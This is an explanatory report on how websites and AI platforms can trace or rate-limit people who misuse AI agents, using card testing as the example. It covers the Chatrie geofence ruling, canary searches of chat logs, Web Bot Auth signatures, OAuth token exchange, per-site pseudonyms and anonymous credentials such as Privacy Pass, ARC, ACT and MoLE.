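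The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to conduct a search, and the judge who issues it must find probable cause and specify what they may look for. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that obtaining a week of a suspect's phone locations was a search. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the question at issue in *Chatrie* was whether obtaining a few hours of such data was also a search.

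On 29 June 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that they did. The government had argued that a short period reveals little, and that Chatrie gave up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that even brief tracking can reveal a visit to a doctor or a place of worship, and that people do not share information with the state just by using their phones normally. Justice Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The dissent also stressed that the boundary centred on a public place. The majority answered that it also included a church, and that the second stage showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

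The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid. It set aside the earlier judgment and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether each of the warrant's three stages was specific enough and had probable cause. Chatrie may lose even if the warrant was defective, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith. The Fifth Circuit (2024) allowed such evidence even though it held that geofence warrants like the one before it were unconstitutional.

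No Supreme Court decision yet covers conversations with an AI. The law firm Perkins Coie calls their constitutional protection an open question, though speakers on a panel it summarises thought existing precedent supports requiring a warrant. *Chatrie* strengthens the case for a warrant, because the majority compared location records to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. The instructions someone gives an agent seem at least as personal. In practice, OpenAI (2025) requires a search warrant or equivalent before giving American authorities the content of users' conversations, except in emergencies. For other user data, it also accepts a subpoena or court order.

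### Whether searching everyone is justified

The main argument for reverse searches is that some crimes, like those of the bank robber and the card tester, leave no suspect to start from. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that its warrant was specific because it sought particular information that Google probably had. A canary strengthens this argument. Virginia police inferred from a video that the robber was using a phone and hoped that Google had recorded it. An investigator who has watched an agent read a unique string knows that, if the agent uses that provider's model, the string reached the provider.

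When investigators don't know which model the agent uses, the protocol has them send the same request to several providers, and all but one of those providers will search their customers' sessions without finding a match. A judge who requires probable cause for each company might well refuse most of those requests.

The other argument for tracing after the fact is that it spares honest customers from identifying themselves on every visit. Chocron and colleagues point out that nobody has to register in advance and that a user's identity becomes relevant only after an incident.

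Opponents object to the first step, no matter how few people the search ultimately identifies. Chatrie's lawyers compared it to a general warrant, which let officials search wherever they liked and which the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, wrote that the government conducts a search when it compels a company to "rummage through" someone's data. The majority's reasoning concerned data that the police acquired. In a canary search, the police would acquire only the matches, so whether the other 9,999 users have any claim may depend on which approach later courts follow.

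The constitutional limits also depend on who requests the search. Gorsuch noted that the Fourth Amendment covers a private company's search if the company acts as the government's instrument. A provider that looks for a card tester because a shop complained is enforcing its own rules, so those limits probably do not apply. A search ordered by the police is different, even if it uses the same software and search string.

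A more practical worry is that a system for finding canaries can be used to search for any other text. A provider that receives a string cannot tell whether an investigator planted it or copied it from a political leaflet. Semantic search is riskier, because a classifier that detects topics and emotional states could also list everyone who asked about abortion or a protest march. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Court Case Highlights Compliance Queries in AI Age* (2026) calls AI logs natural targets for reverse warrants and warns that private litigants can also obtain records that the Fourth Amendment does not protect. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that without firm protection people will hesitate to use AI to learn or seek help.

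Police already seek these records when investigating a range of crimes. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* mentions investigations of arson, fraud, child exploitation and vandalism in which officers sought or used chatbot histories.

### Proposed safeguards

Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authenticated parties with a legitimate reason. The provider would limit how many requests each party could make, keep a record for auditors, and have its abuse or legal staff review a match before acting on it. They also want the threshold to depend on the consequences of a mistake. A rule that produces 20 false matches may be acceptable for choosing which sessions to review, but not for closing accounts.

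Their protocol leaves the provider to judge whether a request is legitimate, and *Chatrie* shows the risk of having no outside check. The police first asked for more data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, concluded that the second and third stages were unconstitutional because officers chose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge.

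A canary search could follow the same stages with a judge at each one. The provider would first report only how many sessions matched. If only one matched, the investigator could ask the judge for the account holder's name. If 20 matched, the investigator would first need a more distinctive canary. A court could also require investigators to file a planted string before using it, so that they couldn't pass off an ordinary phrase as a canary. Reference numbers that a shop had already issued would need a separate rule.

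In July 2025 Google moved location histories from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. A model provider cannot leave the text only on users' devices, because it has to receive the text to run the model. It can delete the text soon afterwards, but then it could not trace the card tester.

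## Credentials that tie each request to a user

A canary search begins after the harm and works only while the model provider still has the text. A credential can instead be attached to each request as the agent sends it, so that the shop's own log has an entry that singles out the tester. How much this helps depends on what the credential identifies.

Many platforms sell to business customers, which build agents on the platform and offer them to their own users. Suppose the 10,000 users on the shop's site come through 100 such customers, with 100 users each, and the shop can block whatever the credential identifies.

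| What the credential identifies | Honest users shut out by a one-hour block | Profit the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| The platform | 9,999 | $30,000 |
| The business customer | 99 | about $300 |
| The user | 0 | $0 |
| A single task | 0 | $0, but the tester can start another task |

A credential for a single task gives honest users the most privacy, but it cannot be used to count one user's requests across tasks. If the tester starts a new task for each card, the 600 attempts appear to come from 600 different users.

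### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out Web Bot Auth, the scheme behind the signatures on ChatGPT's requests. An IETF working group adopted their text as its own draft on 1 September 2026. The scheme works as follows:

1. The platform creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address called a key directory.
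2. For each request, its software lists the parts of the request that it will sign. It adds the time, an expiry time and a random number for one-off use, then computes a signature with the private key.
3. The request carries the result in three headers. One gives the address of the key directory, one lists the signed parts and the times, and one contains the signature.
4. The site, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

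DataDome's *Web Bot Auth* gives an example signature that covers only two parts of the request, the site's domain and the address of the key directory. Because the domain is signed, a dishonest shop can't reuse the signature at another shop. The expiry time and random number let a site reject a copy sent again later. DataDome, which sells bot detection, also says that a signature proves the request is unaltered, but in its example this is true only of the two signed parts. The signature doesn't cover the page requested or the card number in the form, although the encrypted connection protects both in transit.

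A valid signature at checkout shows the shop which platform sent the request and roughly when. It can also give the shop somewhere to complain. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes that platforms publish a contact card alongside their keys, with a name, an address for complaints and the expected rate of requests. The platform writes the card itself, so a site still has to decide whether to believe it.

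Signatures can also help the tester. In November 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, changed its website firewall to let verified agents through by default (AWS, 2025). The tester's requests carry the same valid signature as everyone else's, so they would get through. DataDome points out that a verified agent can still buy up scarce stock or try stolen passwords. Browserbase, whose own signing is in beta, tells customers that a valid signature does not grant access to a site or log the agent in to an account.

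### One key for all of Amazon's customers

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service that companies use to build and run agents, and it includes a cloud browser. The browser has offered Web Bot Auth in preview since October 2025. According to Cloudflare, the browser signs requests with a single key for the whole service, so a site cannot tell one AgentCore customer from another.

AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* describes how a site can block all bots, allow every verified bot, or allow particular bots to do particular things. For example, a supplier could let one finance company's agents make 100 requests a minute on its portal, forbid them from creating accounts, and refuse all other signed agents. The third policy requires a separate key for each business customer, which AWS intends to introduce once the protocol is final.

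AWS does not appear to have done so yet. Its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list the preview in October 2025, but up to November 2026 they mention neither a general release of the feature nor customer-specific keys. The protocol AWS is waiting for was still a draft in September.

Separate keys would cut the number of honest people affected by a block from 9,999 to 99 in the example. They would also give each business customer a reason to police its own users, since it alone would lose access. But the anonymity set would shrink from 10,000 users to 100, or from 13.3 bits to 6.6. Cloudflare stresses that this method does not identify individual users. That is true for a business customer with thousands of users, but a one-person company's key identifies that person, and a small clinic's key reveals the user's workplace to every site.

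### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Credentials for individual users exist mainly where programs connect to each other directly rather than through a web page. Most rely on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you approve an app's request to read data such as your calendar. If you approve, an authorisation server gives the app a token that grants limited access for a limited time, so you don't have to give the app your password.

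An agent can use such a token, but the token often names only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, warns that services then often log the agent's actions as the user's. After an incident, nobody can tell from the log whether the user or the agent placed an order.

OAuth token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, can tie an agent's request to a user. The agent's software sends the authorisation server two tokens, one for the user and one for the agent, and receives a third in which the "sub" (subject) field names the user and the "act" (actor) field names the agent. The new token can also specify which service may accept it, what the agent may do there and when it expires. A token for an online shop might name user 4711 as the subject and a shopping agent as the actor, allow orders but not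 refunds, and expire after 15 minutes.

If the shopping agent passes part of the task to a second agent, a further exchange can produce a token that names the second agent as the actor and still lists the first in the same field. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, argue that each step must narrow the permissions so that no agent gains powers the user did not grant. They found that OAuth handles one step well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a longer chain.

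The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools, restricts how tokens are used in such chains. Suppose the shop runs an MCP server, a program through which agents can search its stock and place orders, and this server calls a payment company. The MCP specification forbids the server from forwarding the agent's token to the payment company, a practice known as token passthrough, even though this would be the simplest design. A server may accept only tokens issued for it, and it needs a separate token for any service it calls.

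If servers could forward tokens, the payment company would see a request that seemed to come straight from the agent, and its log would not show the shop's server. The payment company's limits on that server would not apply. A thief who stole a token meant for one service could also try it at others. South notes that MCP covers the connection between the agent and the server but had not yet fully standardised how the server identifies itself to the next service, so companies often built their own solutions.

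AgentCore has supported token exchange since April 2026. It also stores each user's OAuth tokens, and AWS says an agent can use them only on that user's behalf. In August, AWS added rate limits to AgentCore's gateway, which relays agents' calls to outside tools. A company can set a limit for each user named in a token. A limit of zero blocks that user within about 30 seconds, but the gateway lets a request through if the rate-limit check fails.

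That is close to what the shop needs, but it applies only to calls that go through the gateway. As South points out, an agent that clicks through an ordinary web page bypasses these controls. The card tester's agent fills in the checkout form without having to present a token. Many companies also don't yet use individual tokens. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. A log of a shared key's use doesn't show who was behind a request.

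OAuth-based systems can also ask the user to approve a single step. In a method called CIBA, the agent requests permission for a risky action, such as a payment, and the user gets a message on their phone describing it. The agent can do other work while it waits. South considers this well suited to agents but warns that people who face thousands of requests will start approving them without thinking. These approvals protect users from their agents but do little for the shop, because the card tester would approve every payment.

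### Identifiers for the model provider

A model provider that sees only the platform's account may cut off the whole platform if one user asks the model for help with a crime. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore let business customers send an identifier for the end user with each request, in a field that OpenAI calls safety_identifier and Anthropic calls user_id. OpenAI recommends a hash of the username or email address. A hash is a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input, but the input can't be calculated from it. Anthropic asks for a hash or a random identifier and tells customers not to send names, email addresses or phone numbers. The identifier lets OpenAI block one user without cutting off the customer's other users.

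With the identifier, the platform could also look up the user directly after a canary search, instead of searching its records for a matching session.

A plain hash of an email address doesn't fully hide the user's identity. Anyone with a list of a million addresses can hash them all in about a second on an ordinary computer and look for a match. The same address also gives the same hash at every company that uses the same method, so a model provider could recognise one person across several customers' products. A business customer can prevent both problems by mixing its own secret key into the hash or by assigning each user a random identifier.

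The provider has to trust its customer to send accurate identifiers. A reseller that wanted to protect an abuser could invent a new identifier for every request. The provider could then block the reseller's whole account. This threat gives an honest company a reason to send correct identifiers.

### A different pseudonym for each site

The platform could send the shop an identifier too. If every site received the same one, however, shops and advertisers could compare their records and follow the user around the web, much as they once did with tracking cookies. OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, avoids this with "pairwise" identifiers, which differ from site to site. These are what Pfitzmann and Hansen call relationship pseudonyms. A platform could calculate one as

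pseudonym = HMAC(K, account ‖ site)

where K is a secret key that only the platform knows, ‖ joins the account number to the site's domain, and HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret key into a hash. User 4711 always has the same pseudonym at the shoe shop and a different one at a pharmacy. If the two shops compare their lists, nothing matches. Neither can work out a pseudonym for itself, because neither has K. But if the shoe shop reports a pseudonym to the platform, the platform can calculate the pseudonyms of all its million users at that shop and find the one that matches.

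With these pseudonyms, the shop could allow each user five payment attempts an hour. The 6,000 customers who place one order each would not notice. The tester would get five attempts an hour instead of 600, and would need 120 accounts to try all the cards within an hour. The cards are worth $600 to the tester, so doing this would lose money if each account cost more than $5. The tester could still try all 600 cards with one account in five days, which is a good reason to set a daily limit as well.

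Pseudonyms also reduce privacy. A user whose cloud browser keeps no cookies looks like a new visitor each time. A permanent pseudonym would let the shop connect someone's visits for years, even if that person never logged in or bought anything. The platform could send the pseudonym only at checkout, which would spare the 3,999 people who are just browsing. It could also include the date in the calculation, so the pseudonym changes every day. The shop could then count attempts within a day, but it would have to ask the platform to block a user for longer.

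This protection covers only what the pseudonym itself reveals. Two shops that deliver to the same address can still use it to match their records. The platform can connect everything because it holds K and the accounts.

### Stolen, rented and straw accounts

Every credential described so far leads back to an account, so it identifies a user only as reliably as the platform checked who opened that account. Anyone can get an email address for free, and a phone number costs a little more. Even requiring a payment card may not stop a card tester, who has a supply of other people's cards that still work.

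Checking a government identity document intrudes more on users' privacy, but it is also more expensive for criminals to get around. In April 2025 OpenAI began to require such a document from organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through its developer interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year, which makes it harder to open accounts in bulk. But the check covers the business customer rather than the people who use that customer's product. If a start-up passes it and then lets anyone sign up with an email address, the check doesn't help identify the person behind a request.

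Even a perfect check at sign-up establishes only who opened the account. The tester might use an account in one of three ways that defeat it:

| Account | Who passed the check | Whom the police find |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | The real owner, who knows nothing about the misuse | A victim |
| Rented | The owner, who lends out the login for money | Someone who broke the rules and may know the tester |
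| Straw | A person paid to open an account for somebody else | Someone who may know only a recruiter |

A limit per account still works in all three cases, because it doesn't matter to the shop whose account the tester has used up. How well the limit works depends on the price of an account. If stolen logins cost $2 each, the tester can buy the 120 needed for $240 and still make a profit. If the platform demands an identity document and the tester has to pay 120 people $20 each, the total is $2,400. Large operators can lower the price, as did the resellers who supplied thousands of accounts to those accused of copying Claude.

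Penalties are less reliable than limits here. If the platform penalizes the owner of a stolen account, it punishes a victim of theft, while the tester loses only a $2 login. The platform can reduce this risk by repeating the check when something changes, such as when an account that has only compared prices starts paying with dozens of cards from a new device. The owner of a stolen account would then learn of the theft. Someone who rents out an account could pass the new check on the tester's behalf, but would have to be available and willing each time.

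To let any agent connect to any tool, MCP used an OAuth procedure in which software registers itself and receives a credential automatically. According to South, this created large numbers of clients with no link to a real developer or company. Their credentials worked, but an investigator could not trace them to anyone.

### Whether every agent should be traceable

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It calls for infrastructure that identifies and authenticates agents so that their actions can be traced. The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. They say that the evidence and practice behind the ten principles vary a good deal in maturity.

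The best reason for the principle is that an agent has no legal standing of its own. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent's identity derives from a person or organisation, that anyone can copy a model and run many instances at once, and that a credential can establish what an agent is but not what it will do. Punishing one copy would achieve nothing, so tracing has to continue until it reaches someone who can pay damages or lose something by breaking the rules.

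Cloudflare objects to applying the same identification rule to every client. It favours identification for search engines and cloud platforms, which make millions of requests and can expect little privacy. But an assistant that books concert tickets is doing what its user would otherwise have done in a browser, where the user could have looked at the tickets without giving a name. Cloudflare accepts that a login, email address or hardware key could identify each client reliably, but says that having to present one to websites undermines privacy.

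The two positions conflict less than they seem to. If each user has a different pseudonym for each site, the platform can act as the trusted intermediary that Chan and colleagues propose and trace a reported attempt without giving the shop any names. This meets the principle if the platform keeps the records and answers legitimate requests.

It does not fully answer the objection, because the platform would hold a list that links each user to the sites they use, and a thief, a dishonest employee or a broad court order could expose it. A person looking for a divorce lawyer might reasonably worry more about that list than about any one website. This risk is the main argument for credentials that let a site limit a user without anyone being able to identify them.

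### What the shop can do now

The shop can check the signatures and send the platform its record of the 600 attempts. That should be enough for the platform to find the account if it has kept its logs. In the meantime, the shop can leave its product pages open to signed agents and set stricter rules for checkout, as DataDome suggests, so that the 3,999 people who are only browsing can continue.

The shop cannot yet count attempts per platform user, because neither ChatGPT's signature headers nor AgentCore's identify the user. The nearest substitute is the shop's own customer accounts. It could require agents to log in before they pay and allow each account five attempts an hour. Customers who already have an account would hardly notice, but others would have to create one, and some would shop elsewhere. If opening an account takes only an email address, the tester could have an agent open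 all 120 accounts before the first payment. The shop would then also have to limit how many new accounts it accepts from the platform's IP addresses, which would affect honest new customers as well as the tester.

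## Anonymous tokens that limit each user

When a user has a different pseudonym for each site, the shop can count that user's card attempts, but the platform can trace any pseudonym in the shop's records to an account, even years later. To enforce a limit, the shop only needs to know whether the user behind a request is still below it. In 1985 the cryptographer David Chaum described credentials that let people prove such facts without being identified, and browser makers and network companies are now adapting the idea to agents.

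### Blind signatures and nullifiers

Suppose the platform gave each user 20 numbered, digitally signed vouchers a day, and the shop required one voucher per payment attempt. The shop could check the signatures, but the platform could record which numbers it gave each user and later trace any voucher to its user. A blind signature prevents this because the signer never sees the number it signs. It works like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the sheet inside.

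This example uses toy numbers to show the calculation for RSA, a common signature scheme. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. The signer's public key is 3 and its private key is 7.

1. The user's software picks a secret number, 5, and a random blinding factor, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the signer.
2. The signer raises 7 to the power of its private key. 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28, which it sends back.
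3. The software divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14, a valid signature on 5.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

The signer has seen 7 and 28, while the shop sees 5 and 14. Exactly one blinding factor would turn 5 into each blinded number the signer has received, so comparing their records doesn't reveal where the voucher came from. Real keys have more than 600 digits, and the software scrambles the secret number with a hash before blinding it.

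The 5 in this example is the nullifier, a one-off value that exposes reuse without revealing who holds the voucher. In practice it is a random 32-byte string. The shop keeps a list of the nullifiers it has accepted and refuses any voucher that repeats one, so copying a voucher is pointless.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A blind signature works only once, because the user has to show it. Newer schemes let users prove that they hold a valid signature without showing it. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

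A simple example is Claus Schnorr's proof that someone knows a secret x. Everyone knows y = gˣ, but it is calculated in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work out x from y.

1. The user picks a random k and sends t = gᵏ.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, c.
3. The user sends s = k + cx.
4. The verifier checks that gˢ = t × yᶜ.

Someone who doesn't know x can prepare for at most one value of c, because anyone who could answer two challenges for the same t could calculate x from the two answers. The verifier learns nothing about x, because anyone can choose c and s first and then calculate a t that fits, and the result looks just like the record of a genuine proof. A genuine proof convinces the verifier because the user had to commit to t before seeing the challenge.

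Proofs like this can also cover hidden amounts. In Cloudflare's example, an account has 12 credits. The user proves that each of several hidden digits is 0 or 1, and that together they form the hidden balance in binary (1100). A negative balance can't be written this way, so the verifier knows the account isn't overdrawn without learning the balance.

### Privacy Pass step by step

Privacy Pass is the most widely used system of this kind. According to Mozilla, it dates from 2018 and was meant to spare Tor users some of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. Cloudflare now handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide their customers' IP addresses.

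For agents, Cloudflare proposes that the platform act as the attester, the party that vouches for each user. If the shop allows 20 payment attempts per user per day, the system works as follows:

1. The user logs in to the platform, which checks that this user has not yet received the day's 20 tokens.
2. The client software creates 20 random nullifiers, blinds them and sends them to an issuer that the shop trusts.
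3. The issuer signs them, and the client removes the blinding. Each token consists of a nullifier and its signature.
4. At checkout, the agent sends one token with the payment.
5. The shop checks the signature and makes sure that the nullifier is new. It then stores the nullifier and processes the payment.

The card tester runs out of tokens after 20 attempts, and the other 9,999 users are unaffected. If a platform lets its users have too many tokens, the issuer can stop trusting that platform.

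The platform runs the sessions, so it can see which user spends which token. But if it deletes its session records, no one can trace the nullifiers in the shop's log back to users, whereas pseudonyms would still be traceable.

Cloudflare considers Privacy Pass only a partial solution for agents, for three reasons. The first is that the issuer has to sign every token separately, and for each one the client sends 256 bytes and gets 256 back. For a million users with 20 tokens a day, this comes to about 10 gigabytes of data and, at Cloudflare's measured speed, 15 hours of processor time, even though most of those users will never pay at this shop. A client could avoid most of this by fetching a token only at checkout, but then the issuer and the shop could match the token request to the purchase by their timing.

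Users also can't safely spend the same token at two sites, because both would see the same nullifier and could link the visits. To allow 20 attempts at each of 100 shops, the issuer would have to sign 2,000 tokens per user. The tester could then spend all 2,000 at the same checkout, unless the issuer had tied each token to a shop in advance.

Finally, nobody can cancel a token after the issuer has signed it. If the shop recognises an attack at the first attempt, the tester still has 19 tokens. The issuer could void them by changing its key, but this would void everyone else's too.

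### One credential for many requests

With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the issuer signs one credential, from which the client can make up to N tokens for each site by itself. For each token, the client combines its secret with the site's name and a number from 1 to N that it has not yet used there. The client sends the result, called a nullifier, with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a valid credential. If the client reuses a number at the same site, it produces the same nullifier, so the site can refuse the second attempt. The same number produces an unrelated nullifier at another site, so the two sites cannot link the visits. An agent can also use several tokens at once. But ARC alone has no way to cancel a credential, so an attacker can always make N requests at every site.

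Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential contains a hidden balance, such as 20 credits, and a nullifier. At checkout, the client reveals the nullifier and proves that the balance covers the charge. The shop then issues a replacement credential with a new nullifier and the reduced balance, without seeing either.

Because the shop issues a new credential after every request, it can decide how many credits to deduct based on the outcome. Suppose the client offers five credits per payment, and the shop refunds four if the payment succeeds and none if the bank declines the card. An honest customer could make 15 successful payments and still have enough credits for one mistyped card number, while a tester whose cards nearly all fail would get only about four attempts. If the shop is sure it is under attack, it can refuse to issue a new credential. However, an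 agent must wait for each new credential before it can make another request.

Cloudflare suggests combining the two. A user would get an ARC credential that allows one use per site and exchange it at each site for an ACT credential. Each site could then keep its own hidden balance for every user, and nobody could get a second balance at the same site from the same ARC credential. Cloudflare has built a small demonstration in which an agent receives an ACT credential for three requests and uses one each time it fetches a pizzeria's menu.

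In the current form of both schemes, a site needs the issuer's private key to check a credential. A credential from Cloudflare would therefore work only at sites that use Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

### What Cloudflare measured

Cloudflare compared the two schemes with two kinds of Privacy Pass token. One uses blind RSA signatures, as in the example above. The other uses a faster technique called VOPRF, but only someone with the issuer's private key can check its tokens. The figure for issuing 1,000 RSA tokens is the measured figure for one multiplied by 1,000.

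| Scheme | Server time to issue 1,000 uses | Data exchanged at issue | Server time to check one use | Data the client sends per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA tokens | 2,690 ms | 512 KB | 0.04 ms | 300 bytes |
| VOPRF tokens | 99 ms | 64 KB | 0.06 ms | 96 bytes |
| ARC | 1.35 ms | 0.7 KB | 0.74 ms | 288 bytes |
| ACT | 0.25 ms | 0.3 KB | 1.79 ms | 1,867 bytes |

Issuing an ARC credential is about 70 times as fast as issuing 1,000 VOPRF tokens, but checking each use takes 13 times as long. If the user makes all 1,000 requests, ARC takes 741 ms of server time and VOPRF takes 156 ms. The totals are equal at about 140 requests, so ARC takes less server time when most people use little of their allowance, as on a platform where only 1% of users visit the shop in a given hour. Issuing a million ARC credentials would take 22 minutes of processor time, compared with 15 hours for the day's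 RSA tokens, and the credentials would work at every site that accepts them.

ACT's messages are larger because each one includes a proof about the balance. But two milliseconds and two kilobytes hardly matter compared with the time a bank takes to approve a payment.

### The price of thirty accounts

At 20 attempts per account per day, the tester needs 30 accounts to try all 600 cards in one day. The working cards are worth $600 in total, so an attempt is worth $1 on average and an account with 20 attempts is worth $20. The tester profits if each account costs less than $20.

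| The shop's daily rule | Attempts per account | Accounts needed for 600 cards | Account price at which the tester breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts | 20 | 30 | $20 |
| 5 attempts | 5 | 120 | $5 |
| 20 credits, 5 for each declined card | about 4 | about 150 | about $4 |

A tester who buys stolen logins at $2 each can still profit under all three rules, but one who pays people $20 each to open accounts can't profit under any of them. To make stolen logins unprofitable, the shop would have to allow only one attempt per day, and a customer who mistyped a card number would then have to wait until the next day. A patient tester could instead use one account for 30 days, but the banks may have cancelled many of the cards by then.

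Anonymity also makes it harder to notice one person using many accounts. If 30 accounts each made exactly 20 attempts and failed at most of them, the shop could see that pattern with pseudonyms, but with ARC or Privacy Pass tokens it would see only 600 separate attempts. The platform could still spot the pattern by comparing the accounts' sessions.

### PACT and the MoLE drafts

So far the platform has vouched for the users, but a shop might also trust a bank, a phone company or another shop to vouch for them. In May 2026, Cloudflare hosted a workshop in London on reusing such checks across sites. Schlesinger (2026), a Google engineer, reported that participants made this their top priority and decided that it should also cover AI agents in browsers. In June, Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. TechSpot's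 *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reports that the group plans to submit PACT for standardisation.

The technical design is called MoLE. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, divide the work between an anchor, which vouches for users it knows, and a moderator, which sets and enforces a site's limits. If the agent platform is an anchor and the shop is its own moderator, three exchanges take place:

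1. The platform gives a user in good standing an endorsement, which the client stores.
2. At the user's first checkout, the client proves that it has an unused endorsement from one of the anchors the shop accepts, without revealing which one. The shop records the endorsement's nullifier and issues a credential with a starting balance.
3. For each payment, the client presents the credential, learns whether the shop accepts it, and receives an updated one, much as with ACT.

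The client hides the anchor from the shop because it can reveal something personal, such as that a clinic or a political party vouched for the user. A list of all a user's anchors could also be distinctive enough to identify them.

*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) hides which anchor endorsed the client with a proof that the endorsement is valid under one of several keys. The usual construction relies on the fact that anyone who chooses the challenge themselves can fake a Schnorr proof. The client makes one proof per anchor. The shop, as verifier, fixes only the sum of the challenges, so the client can choose the challenges for all but one proof and fake those proofs. It needs a genuine endorsement to complete the remaining proof, and the shop can't tell which proof that is.

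Their other method uses signed documents that people may already have, such as a digital driving licence. The client proves that an accepted authority issued the document without revealing its contents. It calculates the nullifier from a secret in the document and the current period, so each document yields only one nullifier per period.

An agent could carry its user's credentials, so that the user's balance falls when the agent misbehaves. A shop could not tell from the credential whether the user or the agent was shopping. Alternatively, the company that runs the agents could be their anchor, and sites could decide whether to accept it. This would work for the shop without requiring anything new from users.

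The MoLE drafts date from 6 July 2026 and expire on 7 January 2027 unless their editors renew them. They leave many questions open, including how anchors and moderators should change their keys. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss the design, a much earlier stage than adoption by a working group. PACT was still not in operation at the end of July, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

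### Anonymous Bot Authentication

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies the same methods to automated programs, including crawlers that don't work for any particular person. Rescorla and Barnes worry that signatures that identify a platform by name let sites discriminate against individual bots. In their design, a bot's operator registers with an anchor, which might check that the operator is a registered company or collect $100. The bot can then prove to any site that this anchor has approved it. The site normally learns which anchor approved the bot but cannot distinguish the anchor's bots from one another.

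The bot can use one endorsement at any number of sites because the nullifier depends on both the site's name and the time period. Rescorla and Barnes point out that the licence-based method in MoLE appears to leave out the site's name. If so, two shops that a person visits in the same period would receive the same nullifier and could link the visits. Someone has reported this to the MoLE editors as an issue to resolve.

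The design can limit each bot's requests, restrict access to bots that meet some condition, and serve different content to bots than to people. Rescorla and Barnes also list what it cannot do:

- keep lists of particular bots to admit or refuse
- audit a bot's behaviour
- authenticate services that work for the site itself

A site could approximate a list of approved bots by using many anchors with narrow policies, but each bot would then have fewer others to hide among. In general, they write that any control that requires the abuser's identity is incompatible with anonymous authentication. They add that two clients could pool their allowances if they use different sites, that cheap registration lets one operator collect many credentials, and that attacks such as password guessing become harder to recognise.

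The limit applies to whoever registers, so if the agent platform registered as a single bot, all 10,000 users would share one limit. The shop would again have to choose between allowing 600 card attempts and losing thousands of orders. To limit the tester alone, the platform would have to be the anchor and give each user a separate endorsement. According to its own text, the draft has not yet had significant security analysis.

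### Paying for model calls without a name

Anonymous credentials can also let people pay for a language model without linking the payment to their use of it. Mozilla reports that Apple uses Privacy Pass to authenticate users of Private Cloud Compute, its servers for AI tasks, without linking their activity to their identity. The search company Kagi uses Privacy Pass for private searches. In these systems, a few parties agree in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them, which avoids most of the problems of an open web.

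ACT would suit payment per call, because nobody knows in advance how long a model's answer will be. A user might buy 1,000 credits by card and receive one credential. For each call, the client would offer 50 credits, and if the answer cost 18, the provider would return a credential with the unused 32 added back. The provider would know that someone had paid for the call, but not who. An agent that makes several calls at once would need several credentials.

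Anonymous payment might not make the calls themselves anonymous. An agent usually sends the model the whole task so far at each step, so the provider could link the calls in a session by their content, which may also include a name or an address. Users who call a provider directly would gain more from anonymous payment than users of a shared platform, who would gain little because a separate model provider already sees only the platform's account.

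The provider would lose some ways of finding abusers. A canary search would lead to a session that isn't linked to an account. Anthropic reportedly detected the network of accounts copying Claude partly by matching payment patterns, but anonymous credits would hide which payment funded which use. Prepayment also doesn't limit an abuser who is willing to pay, so the provider would depend more on refusing harmful requests as they arrive.

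### Whether a system can have all three properties

Cloudflare claims that a system can be only two of three things: decentralised, anonymous and accountable. This is a rule of thumb, and Cloudflare does not treat it as final. It calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web and hopes to build something that is also private and accountable.

Schlesinger and colleagues note that in MoLE, an abuser who can make X requests before losing a credential and has E endorsements can make X × E requests in total. If the shop accepts only one anchor, which gives each person one endorsement, the tester gets 20 attempts, but everyone depends on that anchor and the shop knows which one vouched for them. If the shop accepts 30 anchors and the tester has an account with each, the tester gets 20 × 30 = 600 attempts. Accepting more anchors makes the system more open and hides more about each user, but it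 also allows more abuse per person.

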